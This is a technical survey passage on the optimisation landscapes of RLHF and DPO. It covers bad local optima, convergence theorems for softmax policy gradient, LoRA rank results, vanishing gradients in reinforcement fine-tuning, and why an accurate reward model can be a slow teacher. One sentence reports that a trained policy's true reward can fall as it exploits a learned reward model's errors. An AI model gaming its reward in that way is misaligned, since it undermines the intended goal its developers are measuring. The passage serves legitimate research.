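The two methods also have different global optima here, at 17 for RLHF and at −10.3 or 1.26 for DPO. This does not contradict Swamy and colleagues' theorem for restricted policy classes, because the theorem assumes realisability.

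### Which restricted families have traps

The one-weight model is a small log-linear policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of its fixed features. Most of the theory for such policies concerns expected reward without a KL penalty. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that there can be exponentially many suboptimal local maxima in the worst case. The evidence suggests that how well the features fit the rewards does not determine whether such maxima appear.

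Mei, Dai and colleagues constructed problems with four responses, rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two features per response. In one, gradient ascent reaches the best response from every starting point. Swapping the features of the second and third responses produces a problem in which gradient ascent can get stuck at a reward of 8, surrounded by regions with rewards of 6 and 7. Yet the best linear fit to the rewards has almost the same error in both problems, 14.2 and 14.3.

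Gradient ascent can fail even when the features fit the rewards perfectly. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives a problem with three responses whose rewards of 12, 8 and 4 are an exact weighted sum of two features. Gradient ascent still fails from some starting points at any step size. This doesn't contradict the argument about θ*, which needs β to be positive. Without a penalty, θ* is infinitely far away, and moving toward it no longer guarantees that gradient ascent will succeed.

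The order of the responses is a better guide to whether gradient ascent will find the best one than the quality of the fit. Lin and colleagues note that, with a single feature, gradient ascent always reaches the best response if the feature ranks the responses in the same order as the reward. Length does not, because it places the medium answer between the other two, while the reward places it last. A feature with the values 0, −1 and 1 for the short, medium and long answers would match the reward's order, and a model that used it would have no bad local optimum.

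With several features, some weighted sum of them must reproduce the ranking, and even that does not suffice. For three responses with feature vectors φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, from best to worst, Lin and colleagues also require that

(φ₂ − φ₃) · (φ₁ − φ₃) > 0.

The condition means that a change of weights that favours the second-best response over the worst must also favour the best over the worst. Otherwise, a model learning to avoid the worst response makes the best one even rarer. The product is −4 in the failing example and 12 in a similar example that always succeeds. Lin and colleagues extend the condition to any finite number of responses and to noisy rewards. They also correct Mei, Dai and colleagues' main theorem for ordinary gradient ascent, which relied on a weaker condition that a counterexample has since shown to be insufficient.

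These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Mei, Dai and colleagues tested a problem with six responses in which no weighted sum of the features gives the right ranking, but gradient ascent still reached the best response from the starting point they tried. The outcome also depends on the algorithm. They also tested natural policy gradient, whose steps in this setting come from a least-squares fit of the features to the rewards. It solved the four-response problem where ordinary gradient ascent got stuck, but failed on another that gradient ascent solved.

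### Convergence theorems for softmax policy gradient

The strongest guarantees are for the tabular case, and many cover multi-step problems. For a language model, the state at each step is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so the effective number of steps is 1/(1 − γ).

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that policy gradient converges to the optimal policy when a softmax policy has a separate, freely adjustable score for every state and action. The result covers expected reward without a penalty and does not include a convergence rate. It assumes exact gradients, a starting distribution that includes every state, and small steps, at most (1 − γ)³/8 according to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning,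 Games and Control* (2023). The optimal policy always takes the best action, and a softmax policy can only approach it as the scores grow without limit.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues added a rate. For a single state with K actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a uniform starting policy, the shortfall after t steps is at most 5K²/t. Their proof uses the inequality

‖gradient‖ ≥ π(best action) · shortfall.

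The gradient can therefore be small either because the policy is nearly optimal or because it almost never takes the best action. The second case occurred in an experiment with three actions, whose rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A run that started with probabilities of (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) was close to the optimum after 100 steps. A run that started at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) drifted towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to escape, because that action began five times as likely as the best one and its score grew faster.

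An entropy bonus speeds up convergence. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that with the bonus, the shortfall shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the smallest probability the policy assigns to any action during training. The bonus keeps that probability above zero.

Convergence in the limit can still be useless in practice. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems with at most three actions per state in which policy gradient without a penalty needs at least

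(c₁/η) · |S|^( 2^( c₂/(1−γ) ) )

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. Here η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The bound holds even with exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and a uniform starting distribution over states, provided that γ is above 0.96 and there are enough states.

The states that matter form a chain, and each one takes at least roughly as long as the state two places before it, raised to the power of 1.5. If one state took 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion steps. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem guarantees that training eventually succeeds, so no local optimum is involved.

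Li and colleagues' bound applies to ordinary policy gradient. For natural policy gradient in the tabular case, Agarwal and colleagues proved that 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps are enough to get within ε of the optimal value, regardless of the number of states and actions. Li and colleagues see this contrast as one reason that PPO, which builds on the natural gradient, works well in practice. Their example is also a worst case that text generation may not resemble, and it no longer applies if one treats a whole response as a single action.

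Two papers from 2026 come closer to the objective used in preference tuning. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, analyse tabular policies with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and the KL divergence is one of the penalties they allow. For a single prompt with whole responses as actions, their inequality becomes

‖∇J‖² ≥ β · (smallest response probability)² · shortfall.

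Training with sampled gradients provably converges, but with a softmax and a KL penalty, the proven bound on convergence time is exponential in at least one property of the problem. Replacing both the softmax and the penalty with versions based on the Tsallis divergence makes the bound polynomial.

In *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) extend exponentially fast convergence to log-linear policies with a KL penalty. They assume exact gradients, infinitely small steps, and features that can represent the long-run value of every action under every policy. They also assume that no non-trivial weighted sum of the features reaches its maximum on a set of actions with positive reference probability. For features that always add up to one, this last condition covers only weights that sum to zero. A finite set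 of responses always violates the condition, since some response attains the maximum and has positive reference probability. With whole responses as actions and exactly linear rewards, the argument about θ* gives convergence without the condition. That argument does not apply directly to token-by-token problems, because a token's value depends on how the policy will continue.

### What a transformer breaks

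The tabular theorems mainly assume that the model can adjust each response's probability separately. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cannot do this because it has far fewer weights than possible responses. An update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. A zero gradient therefore no longer implies that every response has the same penalised reward, because different responses' contributions to the gradient of a shared weight can cancel, as they do at θ = −13.

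Theorems about log-linear policies allow shared weights but assume fixed features. A transformer's next-token policy would be log-linear if developers trained only its last layer. In practice they usually train many layers or add small trainable matrices inside them, so the features change along with the weights that combine them. The earlier model with log-odds a·b had a saddle point for this reason, even though it could represent the optimal policy. Even with fixed features, Chen and colleagues consider it unclear how Lin and colleagues' ordering conditions would extend to problems with several steps.

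Even if the theorems applied to a transformer, the rates they guarantee would be too slow to be useful. With 10^510 possible responses of a hundred tokens, the bound 5K²/t falls below 0.1 only after more than 10^1,000 steps. In Labbi and colleagues' inequality, the squared probability of the least likely response would be below 10^−1,000. Real training may be far faster than these worst-case guarantees, but they cannot explain why.

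Breaking a theorem's assumptions does not always make training harder. The tabular theorems need a starting distribution that includes every state, because training a table on some prompts does not improve it on others. Mei, Xiao and colleagues show that without such a distribution, policy gradient can converge to a policy that is not optimal. A transformer shares weights across prompts, so it can improve on prompts outside the training set. An objective may also have no bad local optima even when no theorem rules them out. In the length example, adding one weight removed the barrier completely, and real networks have billions of weights.

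## What is known about gradient descent on large networks

In the length example, adding one weight turned a local optimum into a point from which gradient ascent could keep improving. A common argument extends this to real networks. At a local minimum the loss falls in no direction, and each added weight adds a direction in which it might fall. A network with billions of weights should therefore have few bad local minima, and most of its other stationary points should be saddles. This argument is only a heuristic, because a network's structure can prevent the loss from falling in many directions at once.

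### What extra weights change

In one simple network, each hidden unit computes max(0, w·x), with one weight w per unit, and the output is the sum of the units. The target output is 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, and the loss is the total squared error. A unit with a positive weight responds only to the first input, and a unit with a negative weight only to the second, so a single unit can fit either point but not both. The lowest loss a single unit can reach is 1, at w = −2. At w = 1 the loss is 4, and no small change in w lowers it, so this is a spurious local minimum.

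Two units can fit both points, but the bad minima remain. If both weights are positive and add up to 1, the loss is still 4 and gradient descent is still stuck. Adding more units only makes getting stuck less likely. From small random weights, training succeeds if at least one weight starts positive and at least one starts negative. With two units, all the weights have the same sign in half of all starts, and with ten units they do in only one of 512.

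Stronger results exist for linear models. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) applies a classical result to a linear layer whose trainable part is a product of two matrices. If the loss is quadratic in that product, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. A transformer's loss is not quadratic in its weight changes, so the result doesn't apply directly.

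### Leaving saddle points

Training still has to escape the saddle points. The relevant theorems concern second-order stationary points, where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downward in any direction. These include every local minimum but exclude strict saddles, where the loss curves downward in at least one direction.

*LoRA Training in the NTK Regime Has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) builds on two earlier theorems about strict saddles. Gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, avoids strict saddles with high probability if its steps contain suitable noise and every stationary point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle.

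In the earlier model with log-odds a·b, gradient training converges to the saddle at zero only if it starts with a exactly equal to −b, which a random start almost never does. Escaping the saddle can still be slow. With a step size of 0.1 and both weights starting at 0.001, the weights grow by 2.5% per step at first and take about 260 steps to reach 0.5. Starting a thousand times closer to zero adds about 280 steps.

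The theorems also don't cover some bad points. For example, if the log-odds were a·b·c, the gradient and curvature would both be zero when all three weights are zero. That point would count as second-order stationary, even though raising all three weights together would improve the policy.

### Networks that behave as if linear

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, and over a small enough change any smooth function is nearly linear. If f is the network's output, W₀ its starting weights and δ the change in them, then

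f(W₀ + δ) ≈ f(W₀) + ⟨∇f(W₀), δ⟩.

A network is in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime if this approximation stays accurate throughout training. The kernel is a measure of similarity between examples, computed from the gradients at the start of training. A convex function of a linear function is convex, so a loss that is convex in the network's outputs is also convex in δ, and training all the weights meets no spurious local minimum. Jang and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Malladi and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning can stay in this regime. In those experiments, it did so on many language tasks but not all.

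This helps DPO more than RLHF. The DPO loss is convex in the margins, and the loss for training a reward model is convex in the rewards, but the KL-regularised objective has no such convexity. In the length example, RLHF had a bad local optimum even though the model's scores are exactly linear in its weight. So even if a language model stays in the NTK regime, its reinforcement learning stage could still have bad local optima.

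### Low-rank updates

Developers often tune a model without training its full weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank r of 8 cuts the number of trained weights from 16.8 million to 65,536. Training normally starts with A random and B at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. The product BA makes the loss non-convex, as a·b did, even if the network is linear in BA.

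Jang and colleagues studied this remaining non-convexity in the NTK regime. With N training examples and K outputs per example, they proved that LoRA has no spurious local minima if

r(r + 1)/2 > KN.

The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the network's outputs and has a minimiser. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, guarantees that a minimiser exists. The theorem also requires adding a tiny random penalty to the loss, and it holds for almost every such penalty. Ordinary training doesn't add one, so the claim is only that spurious minima are absent "generically".

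The proof shows that above this rank, a second-order stationary point leaves some of the update's capacity unused. This unused capacity allows a small step in the direction of any rank-one change to the full matrix. Since no such step lowers the loss, convexity implies that no larger change does either, so the point is a global minimum.

Jang and colleagues ran experiments on six language tasks with 32 examples and two labels each, for which the theorem's condition requires a rank of at least 11. Training reached the same loss at different ranks and with full fine-tuning, but it was slower at lower ranks, which they suspect is due to plateaus or saddle points. They trained linearised copies of the models, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but don't test whether real networks satisfy its main assumption.

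The paper does not cover DPO, but its theorem applies to it. In the NTK regime each preference pair has one relevant output, its margin, so K is 1. For 10,000 pairs the condition requires a rank of 141. Supervised fine-tuning has an output for every token in the vocabulary, so with Llama 3's 128,000 tokens a single prediction would require a rank of 506. Practitioners often use far lower ranks. Training may still succeed at those ranks, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

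### Global minimum or loud failure

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, drop the linear approximation. They assume instead that full fine-tuning has a global minimum X* whose rank r* is at most the LoRA rank r. They also assume two conditions on updates of rank at most r within some distance of X*. Restricted strong convexity means that the loss falls towards X* with a slope of at least α times the distance to X*. Restricted smoothness means that the curvature is at most β in the relevant directions.

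If 2α > β, every second-order stationary point in the region is a global minimum. Otherwise, a spurious stationary point may exist, but it must use all r ranks and lie far from X*. Its weakest component must also be at least 2α/β times as strong as its r*-th strongest. Kim and colleagues call this "failing loudly" because a developer could notice the update's size and rank. They argue that LoRA is unlikely to end there, since it starts from a zero update and weight decay favours small, low-rank changes.

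They tested this on a sentiment task with RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and on an image task. On the sentiment task, full fine-tuning found a minimum with a rank of up to 749 without weight decay and 3 with a weight decay of 0.01. They then estimated α and β from 1,000 random samples for each LoRA rank.

| LoRA rank | α | β | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.0492 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 0.0539 | 18.7 |
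| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.0726 | 321 |
| 64 | −0.0445 | 0.3371 | none |

The guarantee weakens as the rank grows, and at rank 64 the theorem no longer applies. Even the figures in the lower rows are optimistic, because random samples can miss the worst case. In training runs at rank 8, the usual zero initialization reached the global minimum, while a large random initialization ended in a spurious local minimum with a high rank, a large norm and poor test accuracy.

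The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Without weight decay, restricted strong convexity already rules out any other stationary point of the full loss among low-rank updates near X*. The result therefore shows that splitting the update into two factors adds only conspicuous minima, but not that the network's own loss is free of inconspicuous ones. The length example has an inconspicuous minimum under RLHF. This trap, at −13, is 10 units from the reference policy, while the global optimum, at 17, is 20 units away. Starting from the reference and favouring small changes both lead towards the trap.

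Raising the rank isn't an easy way out. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) rules out spurious minima if

r/r* > ( 2δ/(1 − δ) )²,

where δ measures how unevenly the loss curves across low-rank directions. If one reads Kim and colleagues' ratio of 8.0 as the ratio of (1 + δ) to (1 − δ), then r must exceed 49 times r*, or 147 for a minimum of rank 3. The two papers define curvature differently, so this is a rough comparison. Still, the measured curvature had already become too uneven for Kim and colleagues' theorem at rank 64.

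Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, show more precisely what is lost without linearity. The loss depends on an update T only through TH, where H contains the activations that enter the layer. They prove that, above a certain rank and with a tiny random penalty added, every stationary point leaves some capacity unused, much as in Jang and colleagues' proof. But the last step of Jang and colleagues' proof requires convexity. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues construct a non-convex loss that has a spurious minimum at the zero update, where LoRA starts, at every rank from 2 upwards.

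Their observation also shows a weakness in restricted strong convexity. If the activations do not span every input direction, some rank-one updates leave TH unchanged. Adding such an update to X* creates no gradient back toward X*, so the strong convexity constant α cannot be positive once r exceeds r*.

### DPO near its starting weights

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the linear approximation to DPO itself. Each preference pair has a feature vector, the gradient of its margin at the starting weights:

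Φ = β( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ).

The margin after a weight change Δθ is then approximately ⟨Φ, Δθ⟩, and the DPO loss becomes logistic regression, which is convex. Sasaki and Sato assume that some weight change gives every pair a positive margin. This is plausible when there are far more weights than pairs, unless the labels contradict each other. The loss then has no finite minimiser, and the weight change grows without limit. Its direction converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin for a given length, and only the pairs with the smallest margin determine that direction.

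Training runs on real networks agree with part of this picture. In DPO training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 pairs, the 10% of pairs with the largest cumulative gradient weight accounted for 12% of the total after one epoch and 52% after three. However, any model that quickly fits the easy pairs would show some of this concentration, because DPO gives less weight to a pair as its margin grows. In a more direct test on GPT-2 with 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato combined the change in parameters from actual training with the gradients from the start of training. Their bound on the number of hard pairs requires this calculation to give every pair a positive margin. The linear model therefore got the sign of every margin right, but this does not show that it predicted their sizes.

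It is unclear whether preference tuning stays in the NTK regime. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the odds between two responses to shift by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. If each response has 100 tokens, changing every token's probability by about 10% is enough to produce this shift. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, found that DPO's update to a model with 4 billion weights was about 13 times smaller than that of supervised fine-tuning, but they also used a learning rate ten times smaller for DPO. A small update also does not by itself make the network linear.

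The theory's limiting direction appears only as the weights grow without bound, but its linear approximation requires them to stay near their initial values. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may fail during the training of large models. The theory is best treated as a description of early training, and early stopping may keep a real run within that phase.

### What convergence rates bound

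Papers sometimes claim that DPO converges to its optimum at a standard rate for stochastic gradient descent. For non-convex losses, the standard rates bound the gradient. If the loss is smooth and the step size η is small enough, each full gradient step lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared gradient. The loss cannot fall by more than L₀ − L_min, the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value, so after T steps

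average ‖gradient‖² ≤ 2(L₀ − L_min)/(ηT).

Noise from random batches slows the usual rate from 1/T to 1/√T. With or without noise, the result shows only that the run passes through points where the gradient is small. At θ = −12 in the length example, the gradient is about 0.0000006, yet the policy is 0.400 below the best one. To guarantee that a small gradient means a small shortfall, we need a further condition, such as convexity or an inequality that keeps the gradient large wherever the shortfall is large. The tabular theorems in the previous section rely on inequalities of this kind.

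In *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) use DPO to train a model that repairs gaps in mathematical reasoning. In each preference pair, a formal checker accepts one answer and rejects the other. Proposition 2, in an appendix, states that the expected DPO loss comes within order 1/√T of its value at the optimum. The proof does not establish this, because it relies on an analysis for "smooth, possibly non-convex objectives", which would bound only the gradient. It cites the InstructGPT paper for that analysis, but that paper is not about optimisation theory. The proof also derives smoothness from a limit on how fast the network's outputs change, when smoothness requires a limit on how fast the gradients change.

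The two-weight model is enough for a counterexample. Suppose labellers always prefer the first of two responses, β is 1, and both weights start at the saddle point at zero. The loss then stays at 0.69 however long training runs, although it would be 0.02 with both weights at 2.

The proposition also depends on a lemma stating that the DPO loss has a unique stationary point. The lemma's proof shows that the KL-regularised objective has a unique optimal policy, but different weights can produce the same policy. That policy is also not a stationary point of this DPO loss. With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, the policy's margin on every pair is 1, which corresponds to a 73% predicted probability that the accepted answer wins. The accepted answer always wins in the data, so a larger margin would lower the loss further. The paper's benchmark results neither depend on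 these claims nor support them.

### Paths between tuned models

Researchers also study loss landscapes by mixing the weights of two trained models in varying proportions and measuring the loss along the straight line between them. A hump in the loss, called a barrier, suggests that the models occupy different valleys, often called basins.

With two units, the small network above has zero loss at weights of (1, −2) or (−2, 1), and the loss rises to 2 on the straight line between them. Adding a third unit connects the two solutions by a bent path of zero loss, because the third unit can gradually take over from either of the others. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that the zero-loss solutions of narrow networks can form separate pieces, and that different optimisers can end in different pieces. In its experiments, letting the path bend once greatly reduced the barriers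 between trained models, so a barrier on a straight line doesn't prove that two solutions are disconnected.

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low-loss straight lines between two models' weights are most common when the models share their early training or when researchers have reordered their hidden units to match. Models tuned from the same reference policy share all of their pre-training, so a low-loss line between them would be unsurprising.

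Nikolich and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between tuned versions of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which they trained with LoRA on mathematical problems. Two supervised runs with different random seeds had almost no barrier between them, and the loss was only 0.004 higher at the midpoint. Yet at the learning rate used for DPO, updates from different seeds were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. DPO's update was also nearly perpendicular to those of the supervised methods, at about 0.06, but the comparison between seeds shows that perpendicular updates need not lead to separate basins.

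They do report a sharp barrier between DPO and RIFT, a form of supervised fine-tuning that weights examples by reward, but their printed losses don't clearly show one. The listed losses rise steadily from 2.25 for RIFT through 3.82 and 7.06 to 8.64 for DPO. Whether this counts as a barrier depends on the definition. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* measures a barrier from the straight line between the two endpoint losses, and a steady rise need not go above that line. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures it from the average of the endpoint losses, which would give a barrier of at least 3.2 here merely because the endpoints differ.

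The loss in these measurements was the cross-entropy of the correct final answer when the model had to give it immediately after the question, not a preference loss. The DPO model scored worst on this measure because it tends to write out long reasoning first, although it solved 93.5% of the test problems, compared with 87% to 88% for the other offline methods. The result provides little evidence about the shape of the DPO loss and no evidence about the KL-regularised objective.

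A more relevant experiment would run DPO with several seeds and measure the DPO loss along the path between each pair of resulting models, then do the same for RLHF with the KL-regularised objective. Even if the paths were flat, the models might share a poor basin. In the length example, every RLHF run from the reference policy ends in the same poor local optimum, with no barrier between any two runs.

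## Where reinforcement learning stalls without a local optimum

Reinforcement learning can also stall where its objective has no bad local optimum, because its gradient comes from responses that the policy already gives. Suppose a prompt has a good response with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the policy gives the good one with probability p. If s is the log-odds of the good response, the gradient of the expected reward V is

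dV/ds = p(1 − p).

The gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the good response. This is also the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Because the gradient is always positive, there is no local optimum, but there is a plateau where p is small. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent takes about 1,000 steps to raise p from 0.001 to 0.5, and about 900 of those steps are needed to reach 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning on the good response takes only 8 steps, because the gradient of log p is 1 − p, which is largest when the good response is rare.

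A KL penalty doesn't remove the plateau. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy at p = 0.001, the optimal policy gives the good response 96% of the time. But the penalty's gradient is zero at the reference policy, so training starts with the same tiny gradient as it would without the penalty.

### A bound on the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of a prompt's expected reward satisfies

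‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγ · SD^(2/3).

SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the current policy's responses, L is the response length in tokens, and γ measures how much a change in the weights can change the network's logits. Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one response. The new theorem also covers a policy that spreads its probability over thousands of responses, if they all have about the same reward, whether high or low.

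The proof separates out the responses whose reward lies more than c from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, their total probability is at most SD²/c², so they add at most 4Lγ · SD²/c² to the gradient. The proof then assigns these outliers the average reward, which leaves every reward within c of the average. Equal rewards would give no gradient, because a softmax can raise some probabilities only by lowering others. Differences of at most c from the average add at most 2Lγc to the gradient. Setting c = SD^(2/3) makes the two parts add up to the bound.

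A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero, so subtracting the average reward from every reward leaves the gradient unchanged. For every response, ∇log π has length at most 2Lγ, and the average distance of the reward from its mean is at most its standard deviation, SD. The gradient's length is therefore at most 2Lγ · SD.

PPO has the same problem because its gradient equals that of the expected reward at the start of each iteration. After that, the difference between the two is limited by how far the policy has moved. Adam's rescaling doesn't solve the problem either, because it applies to the gradient of a whole batch, where prompts with varied rewards still dominate those whose rewards barely vary.

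### Flat prompts in practice

Razin, Zhou and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts with almost no reward variation and a low average reward. In NarrativeQA, for instance, the task is to answer a question about a text, but the untuned model often continued the text instead, so all its likely responses were about equally bad.

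PPO changed the reward least on flat prompts, those whose rewards had a small standard deviation before training. The correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of its later change in reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning on NarrativeQA. On ToTTo, a task of describing tables, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. PPO did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets where flat prompts were more common.

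These correlations could also reflect poor sampling, since PPO has little to learn from when a model almost never produces a good answer. To remove sampling error, Razin, Zhou and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained models to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly did. More accurate gradients are therefore not enough to get off a plateau.

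They also proved that, for a linear model with orthonormal inputs, the time reinforcement learning takes to classify an example correctly grows at least as fast as 1/SD², while the time for supervised fine-tuning grows no faster than log(1/SD). The two-response example shows the same pattern, with reinforcement learning taking about 1,000 steps and supervised fine-tuning taking 8.

The usual ways of speeding up reinforcement learning made things worse on NarrativeQA.

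| Training on NarrativeQA | Reward on the training set |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.101 |
| Best of three higher learning rates | 0.053 |
| Best of three higher sampling temperatures | 0.077 |
| Best of three entropy bonuses | 0.080 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.537 |

A higher temperature or an entropy bonus spreads probability over other responses, but nearly all of those are bad too. So the entropy bonus, which provably speeds up convergence in the tabular case, may not help a language model. Supervised examples shift probability directly towards good responses. The supervised phase can be short. After one that used 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase.

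None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences, and the models were small. The supervised phase that usually precedes RLHF may also remove the worst of these plateaus.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

In RLHF, the reward variance depends on the reward model as well as the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what this means for choosing a reward model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the right order. But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give a policy's typical responses almost identical scores.

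Their first theorem covers the KL-regularised objective and any network that produces its tokens through a softmax. With infinitely small steps and exact gradients, the time until the expected reward on a prompt rises by a fixed amount is at least of order

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

This holds for both the reward model's scores and the true reward. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the first gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

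The second theorem compares two reward models for a tabular policy. One is perfectly accurate, but training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response much higher than all the rest, so the true reward rises quickly. The construction is extreme, but a more general version allows almost any pair of accuracies. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, since one policy may often give responses that another almost never gives.

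To test this, Razin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgments. They trained five reward models on preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, replacing the original responses with the policy's own for between 0% and 100% of the prompts. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking of every response but moved the scores closer together. They put all rewards on the same scale, so the variances in the table reflect how well each model separates the policy's responses.

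| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% own responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They then trained the policy for six epochs with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

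After one epoch, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and the gain was −0.28 on the policy's responses and −0.51 on the UltraFeedback responses. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the squeezed one lowers the correlations for accuracy. The authors note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with the gain. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

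Accuracy matters more as training goes on. When the policy was trained with a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the policy was trained on the true reward directly, and it could start to fall as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. In a second set of experiments with Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy. Because it was inaccurate, it produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward. Which of the four public reward models worked best depended on the policy.

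### Nearly equal optima, different policies

If two reward models have exactly the same optimum over all policies at the same β, their rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt, so they give the same landscape. Reward models whose optima are only nearly equal can give very different landscapes.

Suppose the reference policy gives a good and a bad response equally often, and β is 0.01. One reward model scores the good response 1 point higher than the bad one, and another scores it 0.1 higher. The optimal policy under either reward model gives the good response more than 99.99% of the time. But after 20 gradient steps of size 1, the policy trained with the first reward model gives it 94% of the time, and the policy trained with the second gives it 62% of the time.

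A learning rate ten times higher would close the gap on this prompt. But if the second reward model separates responses well on other prompts, the higher rate would also speed up training there, perhaps too much. With a fixed training budget, the two reward models would lead to different policies, even though in theory their solutions are almost the same. The equivalence theorems assume exact optimisation, so they don't cover this difference.

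### Preference variance in DPO

DPO has no separate reward whose variance could vanish, but Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, proposed a counterpart. Draw two responses from the policy and compute the probability, according to the implicit reward, that the first beats the second. The preference variance, PVar, is the variance of this probability over such pairs. It lies between 0 and 0.25. Their theorem bounds the DPO gradient for a prompt:

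‖∇L_DPO‖ ≤ 8βLγ · PVar^(1/3).

The proof follows the same steps as the one for reward variance, splitting the pairs by how far their preference probability is from one half. However, it samples both responses from the current policy and doesn't account for which one the labellers preferred, so the bound is false for ordinary DPO. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so every preference probability is one half and PVar is zero. The bound would then make the gradient zero, and DPO could not start training.

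The first gradient on labelled pairs is usually far from zero. In the two-response example, if labellers always prefer the good response, this gradient has size β/2 for any value of p. Offline DPO can therefore avoid this plateau if its dataset contains the good response, even if the policy almost never gives it.

A second theorem replaces PVar with an estimate from a separate reward model, plus error terms. One error term is twice the largest disagreement between that reward model and the implicit reward. Since PVar can't exceed 0.25, a disagreement of more than 0.125 on even one response makes the bound uninformative.

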